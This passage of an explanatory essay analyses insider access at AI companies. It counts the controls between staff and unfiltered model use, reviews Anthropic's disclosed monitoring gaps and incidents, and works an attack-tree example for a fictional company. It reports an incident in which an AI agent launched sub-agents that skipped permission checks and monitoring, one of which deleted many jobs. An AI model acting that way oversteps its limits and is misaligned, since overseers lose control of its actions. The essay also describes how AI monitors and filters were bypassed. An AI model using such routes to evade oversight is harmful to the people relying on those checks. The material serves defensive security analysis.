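Suppose one colleague can approve, and the AI reviewer is ten times as hard to get past, so that *r* = 0.1. The bank's other figures stay the same:

| Arrangement | METF |
|---|---|
| Colleague only | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Colleague or AI | 1/1.1 + 2 = 2.91 |
| Colleague and AI | 1 + 10 + 2 = 13 |

The AI reviewer is equally strict in both arrangements, but the company benefits only if it needs both approvals.

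The protection an AI reviewer gives also depends on who controls it. If an organisation lets each repository choose whether to enable Copilot's approvals, a repository administrator can turn them on and remove the need for a human reviewer. If a company builds its own AI reviewer, the review gives no protection against staff who can change the reviewer's instructions or replace its model.

AI also writes much of the code that needs review. GitHub doesn't let a person who asks Copilot to create a pull request supply one of the required approvals, a rule that sensibly treats that person as an author. A company that turns on Copilot's approvals should check whether they count toward the requirement for these pull requests. If they do, one person could request a change that the same AI both writes and approves. Even if a different AI reviews the change, the two may share blind spots, as the students'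 separately written programs did.

Companies can limit approvals to certain files, which allows a reasonable compromise. An AI company could let an AI reviewer approve documentation changes on its own, and require human approval as well for any change to filters, logs, permissions or the reviewer's own settings.

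## What AI companies have disclosed about insider access

Outsiders can count the controls at a real AI company only from what has been published. Anthropic has disclosed the most, much of it in accounts of its own mistakes. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Two documents from outside the companies describe how strong the protection could be.

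### RAND's five levels

Discussions of model security often use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND's researchers mapped 38 ways of attacking a company to get its weights and estimated how feasible each one was, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop:

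| Level | Strongest attacker the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of them |

Level 3 groups all insiders as one kind of attacker, although a contractor who rates answers and an administrator who runs the storage have very different access. The levels concern theft of the weights, so a company could reach level 3 or higher and still have researchers who can use a helpful-only model without anyone reading the log.

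The Institute says that current best practice falls short of level 5 and that, unless companies change course, they probably won't reach that level before AI can automate AI research.

### What the fifth level would ask of staff

The preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) describes what level 5 would require. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that companies could have them by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, whose methods include using insiders.

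The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to their access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. Vetting starts with baseline checks and rises to interviews with the employee and their referees at the top two levels. Monitoring also increases with each level, and contractual duties grow from an ordinary confidentiality agreement to restrictions that continue after the person leaves. Two people must authorise critical operations on the protected models. Only staff at the top level may enter the areas with protected hardware unescorted, and a two-person rule applies to them as well.

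The weights stay in enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave is in one building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other measure fails. The draft gives no figure for the limit, but if it were one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes would take

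2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds,

or about 23 days. That would give a weekly log review three chances to notice. Because the limit is physical, an administrator presumably couldn't lift it by changing a permission. Somebody would have to go to the equipment, where the two-person rule applies.

For encrypted links between two buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, which reduces the risk that both fail for the same reason.

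The draft's controls are weaker against the most senior insiders. It adapts American rules for rooms that hold classified information, but the company's chief security officer or site manager approves the facility, and company vetting replaces a government clearance. Both controls therefore rest with people whom the chief executive may be able to overrule. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough or whether governments have to take part. Staff would also need to use the models, so an insider who wants the models' answers rather than their weights would face only the filters and logs that apply to internal use.

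### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic (2023) introduced a Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to its models' capabilities. ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of protections Anthropic now uses, includes a security standard for model weights. At first, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it was meant to protect against. In May 2025, the month it first deployed models under ASL-3, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

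Anthropic's February 2026 report defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access to them. An infrastructure administrator would almost certainly meet this definition, and a serving engineer probably would. A safety researcher who can request a day's access would too. The standard therefore mainly covers threats from employees who cannot request access. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher standard.

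The February report also lists ten notable controls on the weights. Four of them mainly stop outsiders who have stolen a password or are using their own equipment:

- hardware keys for logging in
- a rule that only approved devices can connect
- hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts
- a rule that sensitive operations must come from approved network locations

An employee at their own desk satisfies all four during normal work. The other six also apply to staff: a second employee's approval, limits on the speed of outgoing data, a ban on storing weights outside approved locations, a list of permitted software, separation between networks, and central monitoring. An insider would not necessarily face six separate controls, because some of these may not lie on a given route and several may depend on the same administrators.

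The August 2026 report lists the same ten controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic attached caveats to six of them, redacted the caveats, and didn't say which six. An outsider can therefore map all ten controls but can't tell which ones to rely on.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published two weeks later, says the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. That should lengthen many routes, but the post doesn't say how many accounts had this access before or after the change.

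### Monitoring how staff use models

Anthropic uses AI monitors to check how its staff use its models. In February, one monitor checked at least 10% of the code edits made and commands run by the company's coding agent for more than 90% of employees. The rest had opted out, for example because they worked with customers' data and the monitor's privacy protections weren't yet strong enough for it. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a researcher then read summaries of the remaining flags, along with about 20 full transcripts.

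By August the monitors covered more kinds of use, at very different rates:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent tools | All |
| Other output with reasoning, where the model seems to be using tools | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic where the model seems to be using tools | 0.2% |
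| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

If the monitor samples each request independently at a rate of 0.2%, the chance that it samples at least one of an employee's 100 requests is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

Activity flagged at the first stage must still pass a second before a researcher sees it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August document, points out that the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also threw out most of the real problems. About 50 cases a week then reach a researcher.

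These monitors look for misbehaviour by the model, which limits their value on a map of insiders. Their targets include serious violations of what the user wanted, deception of the user, sabotage of the task, and attempts to avoid observation. A model that does exactly what a malicious employee asks may do none of these things. Anthropic has separate systems that look for misuse such as weapons development, but in February it described them as covering internal traffic "heavily but not universally". Its security team also watches servers and laptops for malicious insiders. An analyst should map the misuse systems and the security team's monitoring as the controls that detect malicious staff, and treat the monitors of model behaviour as supplementary.

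Anthropic says its monitoring has gaps and can be disabled in simple ways, which the company describes only in the unredacted report. Someone from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them and says none was as severe as those it already knew about, which thezvi reasonably does not find reassuring.

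In one incident at Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging the employee's use of AI, and the automatic monitors didn't cover it. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks or any monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

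On a map, that employee's routes to whatever those computers held had no detecting controls on AI use, regardless of the company's average rate of monitoring. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. At the end of August it said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its frontier models, and was building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls may not stop someone who does so deliberately.

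### Eleven months without a filter

Outside vendors supply Anthropic with people who talk to its models and rate the answers. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those filters didn't run on any traffic from the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them, and Anthropic says many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker considered in its analysis of weapons risks.

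The cause was a single setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the filters would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer, although the transcripts survived.

Two mistakes in the map let this continue for so long. The first was a missing starting point. Anthropic admits that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". If a map omits a role, no calculation on the rest of it can reveal that role's routes to unrestricted model use.

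The second was a shared dependency. A map that included the contractors might have shown two controls, a filter that blocks and a log that someone reads. Both depended on the same setting, so they should have had the same label and counted as one. The actual count was zero, because the setting was already on and contractors didn't have to do anything to get past either control. The models' trained refusals presumably still worked, so the contractors' use wasn't fully unrestricted.

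Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything that people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 |
| Exercises in which contractors attacked the model on purpose | 378 |
| Other contractor conversations | 62 |

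Staff read all 62, plus 30 transcripts chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and only a handful of conversations on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, because most of the conversations were short and it thinks serious help with a weapon would take repeated sessions over weeks.

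This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it isn't conclusive, because reading flagged transcripts can't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 missed. Harmful requests are also normal in the exercises, so a genuine one would be hard to recognise there. And the review came far too late for the transcripts to count as a control.

In February, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. An easy way to look for them is to use an account in each role to send a harmless test request that should set off the filter, then check that the flag reaches a person.

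### Contractors and Mythos Preview

In the second contractor case, also at data-labelling vendors, a few people exploited a flaw in a platform to use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic confirmed this in April 2026 after a tip from outside the company. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Claude Mythos Preview, which ran on this route without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or reached customers' data.

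Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and, according to The Next Web, that it had no evidence that anything beyond that environment was affected.

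These accounts probably describe the same event. The month, model, vendor setting and contractor all match. The timing also fits, since Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, exactly two weeks before Bloomberg's story. The main difference is that the press described a group with one known contractor, while Anthropic described a few contractors. Neither the press stories nor published accounts of the August report explicitly connect the two, so the match is unconfirmed.

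A privilege graph based only on the contractors' permissions would have shown no route to Mythos Preview, because those permissions led only to their assigned tasks. Wang and colleagues' count of unknown flaws would have been more useful here, since a contractor needed just one flaw to reach the model without its biological filters.

If the press accounts describe the same event, the contractors' access also spread to people with no role at the company. A map that covers only a company's own staff and vendors would omit them. An outsider raised the alarm after several weeks, so any logs on this route did not work as a control in time.

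### Reviews before staff use

Anthropic also reviews a new model before its staff start using it widely. According to thezvi, this review is much shorter than the one before release, consists mostly of discussions among the main people involved, and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. For Model 2, its most capable internal model, Anthropic began with limited use in places that had better controls.

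The review puts a control between a model and most of the company's employees. It is a weaker control on the researchers who built the model, because they already have access to it. Its value also depends on whether it covers the many short-lived variants that should be listed in an inventory of internal models.

### Who holds which rights

The companies haven't published who holds which rights. From Anthropic's documents, an outsider can list roles, models and controls, but can't draw most of the arrows between them. Doing so would take answers to questions like these:

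- How many people can read the weights, and how many can approve someone else's request to do so?
- Who can switch on the setting that turned off the filters and their log, and does that need a second person?
- Whose use of AI goes unlogged, and are any senior staff among them?
- Does the chief executive need the same approvals as everyone else, and who could refuse them?

AI companies have good reasons not to publish a map of their internal controls. When Anthropic outlined its security plans in October 2024, it described its controls only in general terms, saying it had to balance transparency against protecting sensitive details. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic says it redacts text that might make misuse easier or might reveal commercial secrets to a degree that the public benefit doesn't justify. A public map would be especially useful to a foreign intelligence service, which could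 use it to find and recruit insiders whose role has a control count of one.

Anthropic withheld the weaknesses of its monitoring partly to keep them out of search engines and training data, where a future model might learn them. When it asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither mentioned the ones Anthropic had in mind, an advantage that publication would have removed.

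These reasons apply much more to outsiders and models than to staff. Anthropic makes the redacted text available to its technical employees in general, who have the shortest routes to unrestricted model use. Many of them can therefore object if a redaction hides too much, but the secrecy gives little protection against an insider. Some redactions may also go further than security requires. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the August report before publication, and the model objected that Anthropic had removed a whole incident instead of describing it in general terms. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

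A company can show its map of insider access to outside reviewers without publishing it. Anthropic says that some outside reviewers will see the redacted text. METR has already reviewed the part of the February report about automated research, which doesn't deal with staff access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised no issues with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a whole risk report, but it didn't request one for the August report.

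## A worked analysis of an imagined AI company

No AI company has published enough for outsiders to count its controls, so this section uses a fictional company for a complete example. Its staff, controls and numbers are invented.

The method has been used outside AI. In *Insider Threat Identification by Process Analysis* (2014), Bishop, Conboy and colleagues examined how officials in Yolo County, California, count votes. They interviewed the officials, watched elections and wrote a step-by-step model, which they reviewed with the officials until it was detailed enough. Software turned the model into a fault tree with "the county reports the wrong totals" at the top, and found 12 minimal cut sets. One contained a single step, the recount. Another contained two steps, a rescan that gives a wrong tally and a random audit that fails to report it. Bishop and colleagues then looked up who could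 perform each step and found that the model allowed one official to do both, so two safeguards could depend on the same person.

An analysis of an AI company can follow the same stages. The analyst states the goal, lists the controls, finds the routes to the goal, and then checks who already holds which privileges.

### The goal and the five controls

The analyst writes the insider's goal as a full sentence: "An insider runs the company's helpful-only model without filters, on the company's own computers, for ten hours, and nobody stops them." This goal excludes theft of the weights, which needs a separate map. A log review counts as a control only if it is fast enough to get the insider stopped within the ten hours.

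Five controls stand in the way:

| Control | What it requires | Does the identity system enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: project access approval | A project lead admits the person to a project that uses the helpful-only model | Yes |
| B: filter exemption approval | The policy team exempts the person from the filters | Yes |
| C: second-person review | Another engineer approves any change to the serving software | No |
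| D: timely log review | A separate monitoring team reads the logs within two hours, day or night, and can halt a job | Yes |
| E: production access approval | An operations manager lets the person work on the live systems | Yes |

The identity system is the software that records who has which permission, including who may approve requests and who may read or change the logs. Only infrastructure administrators can change it.

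Some of these controls resemble real ones. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check on new code and configurations that stops an employee acting alone from accessing user data without authorisation, much as C is meant to do. Control E resembles what Google (2024) calls access on demand, in which staff have no standing access to a sensitive role. They give a reason, a colleague approves, and the access usually ends in less than a day.

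To keep the example simple, suppose that nobody can approve their own request and that each control involves a different person.

### The tree and the graph

An insider needs unfiltered use of the model and also needs the monitoring team not to stop it. Unfiltered use can come from a place on a project together with a filter exemption, or from a change to the serving software by someone with production access. If each letter stands for getting past that control, the attack tree is

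AND(OR(AND(A, B), AND(C, E)), D).

Its minimal attack sets are {A, B, D} and {C, D, E}.

The privilege graph has the same routes, and one more row:

| From | To | Control on the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Any staff or contractor account | Place on a helpful-only project | A |
| Place on a helpful-only project | Unfiltered use | B |
| Serving engineer's account | Production access | E |
| Production access | Unfiltered use | C |
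| Unfiltered use | Unfiltered use that nobody stops | D |
| Administrator's account | Any permission in the identity system | None |

An analyst who drew the tree from the list of controls could easily miss the last row, because it contains no control.

### The first count

For each role, the analyst removes the controls its holder has already passed and counts what remains on the shortest route.

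| Role | Starting position | Controls left | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | An ordinary account | A, B, D | 3 |
| Safety researcher | Already has A and B | D | 1 |
| Serving engineer | A place on the serving team | C, D, E | 3 |
| Infrastructure administrator | Can change the identity system | A, B, D on paper, none in fact | 0 |
| Chief executive | No technical rights | Needs one compliant administrator | – |

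The serving engineer could also apply for a project and an exemption like anyone else, but that route has three controls too. The researcher's count is low because an earlier project legitimately needed a filter exemption, and the exemption never expired.

None of the three controls on a contractor counts as a control on the administrator, because all three depend on the identity system, which the administrator can change alone.

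The contractor's count of three holds only if the administrators are honest. A contractor, researcher, engineer or chief executive who has one administrator's help needs nobody else. Counting the insider, the smallest group that can get unrestricted use is therefore one person for an administrator and two for everyone else.

The chief executive would not appear on a map of technical permissions. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a Google book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager. They advise companies to make sure people can say no before building an approval system, which otherwise has little value.

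### Separating the logs

The company first moves the logs, and the list of people who may read or change them, to a second identity system. The monitoring team's own technical staff run that system, and the infrastructure administrators have no rights over it.

NIST, the US standards institute, similarly recommends letting only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging, because privileged users who are being audited may be able to stop the audit or alter its records (CSF Tools, *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*). Open Security Architecture lists related measures, such as keeping the records on a physically separate system and requiring two people to move or delete them.

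The administrator can still grant the permissions behind A and B but now faces D, so their count rises from zero to one. The researcher's count is still one. The chief executive now needs two people, an administrator and a log reviewer.

The change also creates a new insider role, the administrator of the second identity system. D gives no protection against this person, but A and B do, so the new role's count is two. If the company gave this job to the existing administrators to save money, the existing administrators' count would return to zero.

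### A second person for identity changes

Next, the company requires a second administrator to approve any change to either identity system. Google applies a similar rule to its most security-critical services, where even emergency access needs a colleague's approval.

With the new control, F, in place, the administrator has to get past F and D, so the count is two. The ordinary route would require getting past three controls, A, B and D.

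Calculating from the leaves of the tree upwards would give 3, because this counts F twice, once for the project place and once for the exemption. The true figure is 2, because the same second administrator can approve both changes.

The company's lowest count stays the same because the researcher still faces only D. The chief executive still needs only two people, though they are now a researcher and a log reviewer. A manager who looked only at the lowest count might conclude that the second approval had achieved nothing.

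### Exemptions for one project at a time

Finally, the company replaces standing filter exemptions with exemptions that each cover a single project. A researcher who wants unfiltered use for anything else has to ask the policy team again, and so faces B as well as D, which raises the count to two.

This works only if the exemption is narrow. If it covers everything a researcher types during a project, that researcher still faces only D, and the count is one until the project ends. The exemption should therefore cover only the tests that the policy team has approved. Barrett and colleagues describe a way to check this automatically. Google links access to a structured record, such as a ticket or customer case, so that software can compare what someone opened with what the case required. A free-text explanation would be much harder for software to check.

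| | At the start | Separate logs | Second person for identity changes | Exemptions per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety researcher | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Serving engineer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Infrastructure administrator | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest count | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| People the chief executive needs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The columns are cumulative. The chief executive's three people could be two administrators and a log reviewer, or a researcher, a member of the policy team and a log reviewer.

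The company needs all three changes to reach a lowest count of two. Without separate logs, an administrator who obtained a second administrator's approval could get past every other control on the administrator's route. Without that second approval, the administrator would face only the log review. The researcher would also face only the log review without the new exemptions.

Bishop and colleagues also recommend testing a proposed fix by repeating the analysis on the changed process. They accept that a large enough group of colluding insiders can defeat any process, so the aim is to make the necessary group larger, and presumably harder to assemble.

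### Delay

The exemptions take up researchers' time. Suppose the company has 40 safety researchers who each start six projects a year. That makes 240 requests, or about one per working day. If each request takes half a day, researchers wait a total of 120 days a year, although they can do other work in the meantime.

The second approval for identity changes takes less time but may be harder to keep effective. If administrators make 30 changes a day and a colleague spends two minutes on each, the reviews take an hour a day. After a few weeks of routine requests, the colleague may stop reading them. The company could let administrators make harmless changes, such as creating a mailbox, without approval. Google does this with commands, letting staff run safe ones alone and requiring a second person for risky ones. This company would have to treat any change that can affect A, B, D or E on its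 map as risky.

Google concedes that its check on code might slow experiments that involve no sensitive data and the early development of new systems, so some programs always run without it. If the imagined company let experimental servers skip C, a serving engineer would face only D and E there, so the engineer's count would fall from three to two. The company can avoid this by keeping the helpful-only model off those servers.

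Chinchani and colleagues prefer measures aimed at specific weaknesses, arguing that increasing monitoring and security everywhere inconveniences people and signals distrust between managers and employees. The three changes mostly avoid these problems, because contractors and serving engineers would hardly notice them.

### Emergencies

Strict controls can also slow down repairs. According to Facebook (2021), a command issued during routine maintenance in October 2021 disconnected all of its data centres. A tool that should have stopped the command had a bug. Engineers couldn't reach the data centres remotely, and many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate had also stopped working. They had to go in person to buildings that are hard to enter and work on equipment designed to be difficult to modify even with physical access.

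Facebook still considered the trade worthwhile, because the security helps every day and such an outage should be rare. The example shows that the security measures contributed to the delay, but Facebook doesn't say how much.

The imagined company has a similar problem with its identity system. If the system fails and nobody can log in, the second administrator can't approve the repair, so the company needs an emergency way in that doesn't depend on the identity system. Engineers may also want one for everyday convenience. Google found that staff may resist working through a central gateway, and it reduces the friction partly by letting them bypass it in emergencies.

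Barrett and colleagues warn that emergency access can become routine. Reviewers may then approve its use without looking closely. Even a careful reviewer may learn little, because a log may show only that somebody opened a session with wide powers, and a full transcript can be hard to follow. Control D is therefore probably weakest during an emergency, when other controls may also be off.

### One forgotten emergency account

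After the three changes, an administrator's shortest route has two controls: a second administrator's approval and the log review. The analyst tests this result by asking what could remove one or both controls.

Suppose the map omits an old emergency account that everyone has forgotten, and one administrator can still get its password. If the account can change only the main identity system, the administrator no longer needs a colleague and faces only the log review, so the count of controls falls to one. If it can also change the second identity system, the count is zero. The chief executive again needs only one person, and the company has lost all the protection it had gained against administrators.

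An emergency account doesn't have to reduce the number of controls. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends keeping at least two such accounts, with at least one exempt from the usual login rules so that it works when they fail. The passwords should be kept in separate secure places that take more than one person to open, and every login should trigger a high-priority alert. An administrator would then face two controls, needing a second person to get the password and having to evade the alert, provided the alert reaches the monitoring team in time and the account can't silence it.

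Google forbids staff to act alone except when they are locked out of its systems. It keeps the keys needed in that case offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records everything people do with them. If the imagined company copied this arrangement, the number of controls facing the administrator would depend on whether one person could fetch the keys.

Regular tests would help to prevent forgotten accounts. Barrett and colleagues recommend these tests to make sure that emergency access works when needed, and a team that tests its accounts every few months also has to keep a list of them. The company should compare that list with the accounts that exist, since nobody will test an account missing from it.

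### Shared computers

The people who approve requests and those who read logs may also use laptops that the same staff manage. Barrett and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of approvals in large organisations, because an attacker who can take over one centrally managed computer may be able to take over several.

Suppose the infrastructure administrators manage every company laptop, and the rule requiring a second approval covers only the identity systems. One administrator then has power over the computers that colleagues use to approve changes and read logs, so a cautious analyst would put the count at zero. Extending the rule to laptop management raises the count to one, because the second administrator is the only obstacle. If the company also has someone other than these administrators manage the monitoring team's computers, the count returns to two.

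Giving people a second, more secure computer is expensive, and Google found it hard to sustain. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation on a secured phone instead. They add that this protects against a widespread takeover of workstations but not, by itself, against an insider, who can confirm their own request.

### Log reviewers who report to the chief executive

Suppose the monitoring team reports to the chief executive, who can order it to ignore a particular job. D then gives no protection on any route that the chief executive supports. The chief executive needs to recruit two other people instead of three, and an administrator acting on the chief executive's orders has to get past only one control, the second administrator.

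The counts stay the same for insiders who act without the chief executive's support. A table of ordinary roles would therefore show no change, even though the company had become less safe against its chief executive.

The company could have the monitoring team report to a board committee that the chief executive doesn't control. It would also have to choose the reviewers carefully. Barrett and colleagues point out that a reviewer needs to know what an action does and why someone might have needed it, and that close colleagues are best placed to know this. At Google, the team concerned reviews emergency access, because teammates can recognise even well-disguised abuse. A central group looks for outside attackers, whose traces may be spread across several teams. The imagined company could ask researchers to explain unusual entries but leave the decision to halt a job with the monitoring team.

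Even then, the chief executive may not need to persuade three people. The administrators, the researchers and the policy team all work for the chief executive, and some may follow an order without asking what it is for. If both administrators would do so, the log reviewer is the only one of the three who is a real obstacle. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting people refer an approval to a security or investigations team afterwards, or having someone independent check a share of all approvals. When the request came from the chief executive, the referral or the findings of the check should also go to the board committee, and the person who refers a request needs protection from dismissal.

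## How far the maps and counts can be trusted

The imagined company's counts are exact only because the example specifies every route in advance. At a real company, the analyst has to find the routes, and may miss some or include others that don't work. Either error in the map can make the count wrong, even if the calculation is correct.

### A test against attackers

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared a map with what attackers did. They knew of no earlier test of this kind. They made the map with MulVAL, a well-known academic program that works out how an attacker could combine software flaws to move from one computer to the next. They gave it the network layout, the firewall rules and a list of flaws from a commercial scanner.

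The test took place in November 2012 on 199 simulated computers belonging to eight fictitious organisations. Scripts simulated staff who browsed the web, sent emails and opened every attachment they received. Two teams of Swedish government security specialists had 48 hours to break in and find secret keys, using only public tools and publicly known flaws. They gained full control of 40 machines.

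| MulVAL's prediction about full control | Machines | Machines the attackers took over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over a machine if MulVAL had called this impossible.

The 34 misses had two causes. On all 34 machines, the attackers used a flaw that the scanner hadn't reported. But when Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL got only seven more machines right. It now found a way into the other 27, but predicted that the attackers would get only an ordinary user's rights, because it assumes this about every flaw that works over a network. After that assumption was also corrected, it got all 40 right.

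The attackers failed to compromise 74 machines that MulVAL had marked as possible to compromise, but this is weaker evidence against the tool, because a team's failure within two days doesn't show that an attack is impossible. None of the attackers was an insider, and Sommestad and Sandström accept that the networks were unusually out of date and that other tools, scanners or attackers might give different results.

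A map of permissions starts from better data than a map of network flaws, because a company's systems record who has which permission, while a scanner may find only about half of the flaws in a network. But MulVAL's mistake about user rights could easily recur. A permission called "edit job settings" might also let its holder switch off a log, and the map would then correctly show who holds the permission but be wrong about what it allows.

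The best check is authorised testing, in which testers get an account in each role and try to reach the goal. They should spend much of their time on routes that the map rules out, because in the Swedish exercise a tester who tried only the predicted routes would have missed most of the ways in.

### How well people find and read attacks

Most experiments on attack trees have tested how people use them rather than whether their predictions are accurate. Opdahl and Sindre asked students to look for threats with attack trees and with misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse a system's functions. The students found more threats with attack trees, though they had similar opinions of the two methods. In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, Karpati and colleagues repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces, and attack trees again tended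 to produce more threats. Misuse cases drew more attention to threats from the early stages of development, so a company that uses only trees may overlook some of those threats.

These experiments show that trees help people think of attacks, but not how many they still miss or whether real attackers would use the ones people find.

A finished tree is harder to read correctly than it looks. In *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) studied 102 students at Leiden University, 53 from computer science and 49 mainly from law, governance and policy. Both groups had the same 90-minute lecture on attack-defence trees. The table shows their average scores on the quiz that followed, which not everyone completed.

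| What the questions were about | Limited technical background | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| The goal at the top | 91% | 89% |
| Leaves | 40% | 70% |
| Defences | 51% | 61% |
| Complete attacks | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of detail | 26% | 37% |

Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that a limited technical background is enough, because only the difference on leaves was statistically significant. But both groups did badly on complete attacks, which a control count depends on. This evidence is thin, since it comes from two ungraded questions and 63 students. The students did better at drawing. When they turned a written description back into a tree, 57 of 89 matched the original on all seven features the researchers compared, such as the number of ANDs and ORs.

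Broccia and colleagues report more encouraging results for technical readers in *Evaluating the Understandability and User Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*. They found good understanding of the trees among 25 such readers, and again among 49 computer engineering students.

Some of the confusion comes from the drawings. *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax* (Lallie, Debattista and Bal, 2019) examined more than 180 published graphs and trees and found over 75 ways of drawing the graphs and over 20 ways of drawing the trees. Very few of the graphs show whether a step needs all of the conditions leading to it or only one. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker needs both of two conditions, but the picture would look the same if either were enough. If one control guarded each condition, a reader who thought the attacker needed both would count two controls, while a reader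 who thought either was enough would count one.

In an earlier experiment, Lallie and colleagues found that people understood attack graphs better than fault trees, and that computer scientists did much better than others with both. In a bachelor's thesis with 36 participants, Gerritse (2026) found that trees were clearer for identifying goals and countermeasures, but graphs were better for listing the routes in a complex case. Neither may be the best way to present results to a board, since Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that master's students had understood risks better from tables than from diagrams with icons. A company could therefore draw the map for its analysts but give overseers a table of the shortest routes, with each step written as a sentence. Two people should also work out each count independently, because a disagreement would reveal a misreading.

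### Maps that software builds

Software can do much of the drawing. Wideł and colleagues describe making large trees by hand as tedious and error-prone, and cover methods that generate them from a model of the system. A generated tree will still lack any route that is missing from the model.

*Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (Eze, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from an attack graph, for a defender who has noticed an intruder once and then lost sight of them. The software works out which places the intruder could have reached since then, ranks the likely targets among those places, and builds a tree for reaching a target.

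They tried this on a three-floor building, an industrial complex and a network of connected devices reconstructed from a public dataset of attacks. They judged the results by how far the software reduced the graph, whether the smaller graph kept the targets, and how accurately the software ranked them. The smaller graphs kept every target. But the first two measures only compare the smaller graph with the original, so they can't show whether the original was missing a route.

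The rankings also depended on numbers the researchers had assigned. Eze and colleagues tried 66 ways of weighting the factors. The choice of target stayed the same as long as the strategic value of each place had at least 20% of the weight in the single building and 50% in the complex. Changing the strategic values could alter the ranking. An analyst at an AI company who ranks routes by invented difficulty scores should expect the same problem, and should repeat the ranking with different scores before acting on it.

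Language models can write an attack tree from a description of a company's roles and controls, and rewrite it whenever either changes. Even if the tree reads well, it may omit the shortest route or include steps that don't work. To check for invented steps, the analyst can match each one to a real permission or have a tester try it. To check for omissions, the analyst can collect routes that the company found through past incidents and tests, keep them out of the model's instructions, and count how many appear in its tree. Even if all of them appear, that is little evidence that the tree includes the routes nobody has found yet, which are probably less obvious.

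### Routes nobody thought to draw

A company can roughly estimate how many routes are missing by having two teams draw the map separately. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ routes, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

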